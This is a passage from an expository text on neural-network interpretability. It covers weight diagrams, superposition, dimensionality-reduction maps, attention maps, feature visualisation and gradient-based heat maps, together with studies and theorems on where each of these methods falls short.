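The first unit counts the switches that are up. The second responds only when both are up, and its weight of −2 cancels the count. A reader can therefore predict that if an engineer deletes the second unit, the light will be on when both switches are up. So a weight diagram of this network passes both halves of the prediction test.

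The diagram also shows differences between networks that compute the same outputs by different methods, which a table of outputs doesn't. The network $y = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$ gives the same four outputs by a different method, with one unit for each case in which only one switch is up. If the engineer deletes its second unit, the light no longer comes on when only the second switch is up.

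Even at this size, a drawing can mislead. NeuroViz can draw larger weights as thicker lines, which Sharma and Rawassizadeh say shows which connections have the most influence. But in the first network, the contribution of $h_2$ can be rewritten as

$$-2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) = -0.2\max(0,\ 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10).$$

The lines into the second unit are now ten times as thick, and every output is the same as before.

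The order of the units is arbitrary as well. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, changes the diagram without changing the function the network computes. A layer of ten different units can be drawn in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, and two such layers in about 13 trillion. Two people who train the same architecture from different random starting weights therefore can't compare their plots position by position. Reordering the units may not make the plots match either, because networks with similar accuracy can differ internally, as Athreya and Rosen note.

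In *The Architect*, Jubair and Yeh (2026) put this kind of arithmetic into Microsoft Excel. Their program turns a short description of a network into a workbook where each weight is an editable cell and each activation is a live formula. It can also lay out the training steps, which helps with faults such as "dying ReLU", where a unit stops learning because its total is negative for every training case. The unit's output is then always zero, as is the signal that should adjust its weights, so the workbook shows a block of zeros. Of 82 students given an assignment with the tool, 76 handed in workbooks, and several added their own charts, but no controlled study has tested whether it helps people learn.

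Jubair and Yeh acknowledge that the workbook "does not make large production models legible". The stairway network has nine parameters, counting two constants that are zero. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. An Excel sheet has about 17 billion cells, so Kimi K3's parameters would fill 163 sheets at one per cell, and reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years.

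A weight in a large network can still be readable if the viewer knows what the units at both ends respond to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its units respond to curves at a particular angle. A five-by-five grid of weights connects one of these to a simpler curve unit in an earlier layer, and the strong positive weights in the grid lie along a curve of the same shape. A viewer who didn't know what the two units respond to would see only 25 coloured squares. The team then wrote weights for curve detection by hand, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original.

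### What a unit responds to

Labelling a unit takes several kinds of evidence. For each curve unit, Olah and colleagues collected the photographs that activated it most, synthesised images to activate it more strongly, and tested it on artificial curves at many angles. When they slowly rotated a photograph, one unit's activation fell while the activation of the unit for the next angle rose. A label that passes these tests lets a viewer predict how the unit will respond to a new picture.

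Other units in the same network were harder to label. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A viewer who saw only the cat photographs that activated it most strongly would call it a cat unit and would not expect it to respond to a car. Researchers call such units polysemantic. They also make the weights harder to interpret, since a connection between two units with five meanings each could represent 25 relationships. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study that also found polysemantic units in a small language model, where units responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

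The best-known explanation is that networks have more learned features than units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the features then cannot each have their own unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can still store them. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial features as two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more learned features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

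The geometry shows why rarity matters. The five features, A to E, are arranged in order around the pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. To check for a feature, the network calculates how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction, subtracts a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. If only A is active, the point lies 1 unit along A, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along its neighbours B and E, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along C and D. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero therefore leaves a signal only for A.

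| Learned feature | Reading when only A is active | Reading when A and C are active |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

A and C point in nearly opposite directions, so when both are active, neither appears in the readings, and B appears although it is absent. Such errors do little harm if A and C are hardly ever active together. More dimensions also give the network more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

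Each of the two stored numbers depends on more than one feature. The number aligned with A also rises with B and E and falls with C and D, so any one-word label for it would be wrong. Many researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations in terms of a larger dictionary of learned features, and studying those features instead of the units.

However, polysemantic units don't prove superposition. Two units can represent two learned features without superposition, but if the features' directions lie at 45° to the units, both units respond to both features. In some parts of a network, the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any reversible linear transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the next layer's weights, and get the same outputs even if every coordinate of the word vectors has changed.

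Researchers now disagree about how often superposition affects the units of real networks. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the *Zoom In* team misread their evidence. He blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on ordinary design flaws. In an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, he found 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He says some that seem to have several jobs grew out of one, as with a unit that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

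Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested labels more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of units in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the unit would respond to a passage, when the comparison was random text. That comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions anything close to the unit's subject. A label of "Colorado" could score well even if the unit responded to only some mentions of the state. But the descriptions also allowed a model to write passages that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which is harder to do with a bad label. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units really are polysemantic.

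Most labels describe what activates a unit, which may not be what the unit contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a unit in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automatically written description does not mention John. They also looked at what units contribute, and found that units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Labelling units one by one therefore looks more promising than it did in 2022, provided someone tests the labels.

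One necessary test is to run the same procedure on an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that several popular methods produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond.

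Even if every unit had a good label, there would be many labels to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many units a language model needs for each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000, although the largest used a smaller share of its units. At one label per second, reading the largest model's labels for a single token would take about 79 hours. Narrow questions can involve far fewer units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 units were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

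### Two-dimensional maps of activations

Another kind of diagram plots the inputs instead of individual units. A layer with 1,000 units turns each photograph into 1,000 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Programs such as t-SNE and UMAP arrange these points in two dimensions so that photographs with similar activations end up close together. The points are usually coloured by class.

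For each pair of points with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, t-SNE computes how strongly $i$ counts $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert a_i - a_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}.$$

t-SNE adjusts the Gaussian width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. It then moves the points around the page until their similarities there match the original similarities as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart.

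Because of this formula, the size of a cluster on the map means little. Suppose a cluster far from all the others spread out to ten times its width. Each $\sigma_i$ would also grow tenfold, so the fractions and the map would stay the same. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Before the division, a point $10\sigma_i$ away gets a value of $e^{-50}$ and one $20\sigma_i$ away gets $e^{-200}$. Both are practically zero, so they give the program almost no information about which point is further.

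Any flat map involves some distortion. At most three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another, while ten equally distant classes need nine dimensions. A map of those ten classes has to put some pairs closer together than others, and a viewer may assume that the closest pairs are the ones the network represents most similarly.

*DRtool* (2025) warns that t-SNE and UMAP often show clusters when the data have none. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites experiments showing the opposite error, in which t-SNE failed to separate clear clusters in real datasets even after reasonable tuning. It also cites work on single-cell genetic data, where both methods often misrepresented which cells were neighbours.

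Researchers often draw conclusions that these maps don't support. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that papers commonly interpreted distances between clusters in maps that don't preserve those distances. Some drew grid lines or labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", as if a position along an axis had a meaning. The same study cites evidence that t-SNE and UMAP are the most suitable methods for identifying clusters, so switching to an older method isn't a simple fix.

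Checking a cluster against the original distances is safer because it avoids the distortion of a flat map. Athreya and Rosen's program joins all points closer than a threshold, raises the threshold step by step, and draws how the groups merge. *DRtool* also works with the original distances, using the shortest network of links that connects all the points, but cautions that distances in high-dimensional data are themselves noisy.

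Even an accurate map shows only which inputs produce similar activations in a layer. In the trial by Colin and colleagues, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. A map of its activations might show a separate cluster for each animal and look the same as a map from a model that had learned to recognise the animals themselves.

### Attention maps

Attention maps appear closer to an explanation because they show which words a model draws on. They come from transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and its attention layers mix information from other tokens into that vector. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with both sports and animal associations and lose the animal ones if "baseball"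 appears earlier.

Each attention layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel. For token $i$, a head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every token $j$ it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies. An attention map is a grid of the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, with darker cells for larger ones. Tools such as BertViz and exBERT draw a grid for each head in each layer.

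The attention map leaves out the values $v_j$. For example, an attention head processing a film review might give "plot" a weight of 0.8 and "dull" a weight of 0.2. If each $v_j$ is simplified to one number, 0 for "plot" and −5 for "dull", the output is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -1$. All of it comes from "dull", although "plot" has the darkest cell on the map.

In 2019 two papers disagreed over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In one, *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied networks that read a text in sequence and then applied a single attention layer. They compared the attention weights with other measures of each word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word, and found generally weak agreement. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for very different weights that left the output almost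 unchanged, which they often found. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can be the reason for it.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, but a real model produces its weights by a learned rule. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give similar outputs with different attention, which was harder. They also found that on some datasets a model did about as well with equal weights on every word, so attention could not have explained much there. Finally, they fed attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network performed better with the original models' weights than with those from the models trained to differ, which suggests that the original weights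 had captured something about which words mattered.

The papers disagree partly about what an explanation has to be. Jain and Wallace expected an explanation to rule out very different alternatives, while Wiegreffe and Pinter allowed an output to have more than one explanation. The second view is reasonable, since even Ben's loan approval had two sufficient reasons. But the darkest cells in a particular map still might not be a reason for the output, as the film review shows.

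Attention maps are harder to read in current language models than in the models from that dispute. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 maps for every prompt. Later layers also work on vectors that earlier layers have mixed. If an early layer has added information from "baseball" to the vector for "bat", a dark cell for "bat" in a later layer may reflect that information. A map is therefore most useful for suggesting an experiment. If a head draws heavily on "baseball" when it processes "bat", a researcher can block that connection and see whether the model starts writing about the animal.

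## Images and heat maps computed from a network's gradients

Olah and colleagues labelled the curve units in InceptionV1 partly by synthesising images that activated them strongly. A program that does this uses the gradient of the unit's activation, which lists, for each pixel, how fast the activation would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. The program can compute the gradient for every pixel at once by working backwards through the layers.

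Researchers use a network's gradients to make two kinds of picture. In feature visualisation, they change an image step by step in the direction of the gradient of a chosen unit's response until the unit responds strongly. To make a gradient heat map, they take a fixed image and colour each pixel by the gradient, usually of the network's output, with respect to that pixel.

### Synthesising an image for a unit

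Let $a(x)$ be a unit's activation on an image $x$. The program looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,a(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2 - \mu\, TV(x)\,\big].$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $TV(x)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much each penalty counts. *SALVE* (2025) uses these two penalties to visualise learned features from a sparse autoencoder, and the same method works for units. The steps are:

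1. Start from random noise.
2. Shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount.
3. Compute the activation minus the penalties, and the gradient of the result.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of its gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often several hundred times.

The program may stop at an image that scores higher than all similar images but is not the best possible one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that someone also has to choose the step size and when to stop.

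A unit with two neighbouring pixels as input and activation $3x_1 - x_2$ illustrates what the penalties do. Without them, no image maximises the activation, which keeps growing as the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0$, the gradient is $(3 - x_1,\ -1 - x_2)$. If the program starts at $(0, 0)$ and moves by half the gradient each time, it goes to $(1.5, -0.5)$, then $(2.25, -0.75)$, and converges to the unit's weights, $(3, -1)$. Raising $\mu$ brings the two pixel values closer together.

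| Smoothness penalty $\mu$ | Best image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 10 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |

With the strongest penalty, the picture is a uniform patch. A viewer would not guess from it that the unit responds to a contrast between the pixels.

People add smoothness penalties anyway because the images are usually unreadable without them. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* explains that units in trained networks often respond strongly to fine stripes and other very small patterns, which fill the image if there is no penalty. Randomly shifting the image helps because a pattern that works only in one exact position stops working when the image moves. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists other options, such as using a second network trained to generate realistic images.

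If a unit does respond to fine stripes, removing them hides part of what it detects. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside biases. The choice of when to stop can also be a matter of taste. For one figure in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues used the stopping points that looked best, and remarked that there is no principled way to choose them.

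The alternative is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. This takes more computing, and the photographs can be hard to interpret. For example, a learned feature in an early layer of a vision transformer may respond to a single small patch, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) displays the patches instead of whole photographs.

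*Feature Visualization* (2017), the article by Olah and others that made the method popular, gives a good reason for synthesising images as well. If the photographs that most activate a unit all contain a bird against the sky, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the sky. An optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. Google Research's 2017 announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, described a progression through the layers of InceptionV1 from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

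### Comparing synthesised images with photographs

If a synthesised image shows what activates a unit in photographs, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit's function is known because training assigned it a class, such as a kind of animal. They picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same class.

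The measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is high when the same units respond most strongly to both images. The results were rescaled so that two photographs of the same class would typically score 1 and two of different classes would score 0. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, which means that a synthesised cat had about as little in common with photographs of cats as photographs of pizza did. The scores rose only in the last third.

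Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs to check whether any unusual image would do badly on this test. One of the collections shares no classes with the network's training data. Two photographs of the same class from these collections still had much more similar activations than a synthesised image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

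The test covers one network, one way of synthesising images and only the units in the last layer. A mismatch in the earliest layers may not matter much, since a recognisable drawing of a cat need not have the texture of a photograph. A mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because they are supposed to respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should include. The synthesised images do activate their units, but the network apparently processes them differently from photographs on the way to the last layer. Someone who controls a network can also manipulate its feature visualisations while barely changing how it handles photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on these visualisations.

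### What a maximum reveals about a function

Even with a perfect search, feature visualisation would reveal at most the inputs that maximise and minimise a unit's activation, and the activation at each. For example, two units that each take a single input between 0 and 1 might compute $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^{20}$.

| Input $x$ | $f(x) = x$ | $g(x) = x^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
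| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two units that both have their minimum at an input of 0 and their maximum at an input of 1 have identical feature visualisations, even if one responds strongly to an input of 0.9 and the other hardly responds at all.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a viewer has some rule for turning the two extremes into a prediction $D(x)$ for every input $x$. For any function $f$ there is another function $f'$ with the same extremes for which

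$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Always guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum gives an error of at most half the range, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. The proof uses two functions. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then climbs to the maximum. The other reaches the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At that point they differ by the full range, so any prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. A viewer therefore can't be sure whether an activation is nearer the minimum or the maximum.

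This holds for neural networks in general, and also if the viewer knows that the function never decreases. Knowing that the function can change only slowly helps with the question of top or bottom. The viewer can always predict the output exactly if they know that the function is constant or a straight line in one variable.

The theorem describes the worst case, and nobody knows how often training produces units that would mislead a viewer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which networks could easily learn. They also found that, across 84 units of InceptionV1, people understood a unit better when the search for its image started along a straighter path (rank correlation 0.36). They call this result preliminary, but it fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes.

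The photographs that activate a unit most have the same weakness, because they also come from near the peak. Looking at inputs from across the whole range fixes this. A single value at $x = 0.9$ distinguishes $f$ from $g$, and Olah and colleagues similarly tested curve units at many angles.

### What people can predict from the images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether people can use these images to predict a hidden unit's activation (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). Participants saw images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

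| Reference images | Correct choices with synthesised images | Correct choices with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| One strong | 65% | 73% |

The synthesised images helped, since participants who saw no reference images did little better than chance. But ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants who saw photographs were also about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experts did no better than lay people. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, respectively. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking one of the two new photographs from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom.

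These results don't contradict the theorem, because a viewer's guesses can be right for the units in an experiment and wrong for other units with the same extremes. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance whether the guesses will be right for a given unit.

The choice between two photographs was also a flawed test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with two models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range. These carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. But 62 people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants still saw the weakly activating images and could use them to rule out an answer without knowing what the unit detects.

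In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The order reverses when the scores are compared with the new baselines, because ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own.

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that can't be solved by elimination. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract learned features from each of six vision transformers, and analysed the answers of 377 participants who passed their quality checks. For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps of where it responded in them. In one experiment, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

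The click scores below run from 0 to 100, with chance at 50. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Training data | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
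| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. The differences in confidence were small and did not track accuracy. Confidence correlated only weakly with agreement (0.30) and with a measure of how well the descriptions matched the photographs (0.34).

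All the models scored well above chance on the clicking task, so the displays as a whole were informative. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the synthesised images, because participants always saw them together with photographs and heat maps. The researchers also used a heat map to define the "correct" place to click, although the broad order of the models stayed the same when they used a different kind of heat map. The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its learned features were in one part of the image. This makes sense for a clicking task, but the result rests on only six models.

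*Feature Visualization* describes the images produced by feature visualisation as one building block that needs other tools. Geirhos and colleagues criticise the method but still consider the images useful for exploration. They recommend viewing them alongside real examples and not treating them as confirmation of a hypothesis. The method has also produced testable predictions in neuroscience. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers used a network to model neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, synthesised images from the model, and found that the images drove responses in the real neurons. Similarly, if a unit's synthesised image seems to show a dog's ear, researchers could test the unit on new photographs of ears, including some unlike the examples that activate it most strongly.

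### Heat maps from gradients

A heat map answers a question about one image. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for a class, the simplest map is the gradient

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

with one value for each pixel.

In the stairway network from earlier, the output near the point where both switches are up is $y = 2 - x_1 - x_2$, so the gradient is −1 for each switch. This correctly indicates that lowering either switch alone raises the output from 0 to 1 and turns the light on. But a viewer who adds the two effects will expect an output of 2 when both switches are down, and the light is actually off. A gradient is reliable for small changes, but the network may behave differently further away.

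A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Suppose a score rises with the amount of smoke $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, because slightly more or less smoke would not change the score, even though the smoke is the only reason the score is high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this gradient saturation.

Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image. The program fades from the baseline to the input, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

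$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the smoke example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the total change of 2 gives 1, the full score. In general, the values assigned to the pixels add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score.

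That property can mislead. If the baseline for the stairway light has both switches down and the input has both up, the output is 0 in both cases. Each switch's gradient is +1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives both switches a value of 0. The heat map would be blank, even though moving either switch would turn the light on.

### The weight-randomisation test

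Researchers at first mostly judged heat maps by eye, with a fair amount of confirmation bias, according to *Back to the Baseline* (2025). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that stays the same after all the learned weights have been replaced can't explain what the network learned.

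The plain gradient passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it sends the gradient back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did those from its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. A sharp outline of a bird can look like evidence that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline comes mainly from the photograph.

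With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once.

A second test randomised the training labels. The network memorised them with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, even though the labels were unrelated to the digits.

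Later studies found problems with the weight test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that it rewards noise. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The maps count as very different, so a method that produced nothing but noise would pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

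Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank in both maps. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In one of these, ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomised.

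Binder and colleagues used a different test, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test. The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed the sanity check there.

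Researchers still use the weight test. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it as a measure of fidelity, and *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to the weather model Aurora. When all of Aurora's weights were randomised, the heat maps became almost uniform or nearly vanished. *GeoXplain* treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a map to be valid. Randomising every layer avoids the problem of intact lower layers, but the result can still depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised a network's last three layers and compared one method's maps before and after. The similarity was 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures but about 0.5 on a third.

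### Other ways to score a heat map

One alternative is to check whether the map highlights the object the class is named after. Datasets often include outlines or boxes around the object, which makes this easy to score. But as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, nobody has marked the evidence the model uses. For the model that told huskies from wolves by the background, a false heat map that highlighted the animal would score better than a faithful one. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports in its title that larger models do not consistently score better on this kind of test.

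Deletion tests do not assume where the evidence should be. A program removes pixels in order of their heat-map values, highest first, and if the map is faithful, the score for the class should fall quickly. Insertion tests start with a blank or blurred image and add the pixels back in the same order. But a photograph with holes in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, so its score may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing.

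The results also depend on how the test is set up. *Back to the Baseline* cites a study in which the ranking of six heat-map methods changed with whatever replaced the deleted pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that the results also depend on the size of the deleted patches and on whether the test tracks the score for the predicted class or the true class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another, and recommends reporting several measures and any disagreements between them.

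Artificial images give researchers more control. *ConEx* (2026) uses FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds. Researchers can remove a beak or a wing, measure how much the output changes, and check whether the heat map gives that part the right importance. The measured change provides a correct answer to compare the heat map with, but only for models trained on these images.

Some user studies of heat maps collect only opinions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience how strongly they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand a decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. These answers don't show whether the students could have predicted the model's output, which the husky and wolf trial measured.

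### Why attributions can fail to predict changes

People often use heat maps, and the equivalent scores for tables of data, to predict what would happen if an input variable changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can't guarantee better answers than random guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

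- **Completeness** means that the values for all the input variables add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity** means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, then each variable gets the value it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

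A model with one input variable shows how the problem arises. Suppose two lenders each use a score that depends only on income, and the baseline is an income of $0. Ana earns $50,000. The first score rises steadily from 0 to 60 at her income and keeps rising. The second rises from 0 to 80 at an income of $40,000, then falls to 60 at her income and keeps falling. Any method that satisfies completeness must attribute 60 to her income in both cases, even though a raise would help her with the first lender and hurt her with the second.

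The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the variable must be able to take any value in an interval around its current one, and the baseline must include values outside the small range that the question is about. Second, the possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are simple and piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

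Now suppose someone has to decide, from the attribution alone, whether raising the variable would raise or lower the output. Let $p_1$ be the lowest probability with which their method correctly identifies a model whose output would rise, and $p_2$ the same for a model whose output would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin does just as well, giving ½ + ½. The proof works like the example of the two lenders. Whatever the model does near the input, changing its behaviour further away can give the attribution any value. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a variable, so an attribution of zero does not show that the variable is irrelevant.

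This result does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient has no baseline and is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a variable. Attributions are also accurate if the model is known to be linear.

This result, like the theorem about feature visualisation, concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three collections of images, then tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but every method was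 close to guessing on images.

The image results are less damaging than they sound, because the questions were about single pixels and people who use a heat map usually look at regions, such as the snow behind a wolf. The husky and wolf trial shows that regions can be informative. But the image results are still a good reason not to read a map pixel by pixel or conclude that a dark area is irrelevant.

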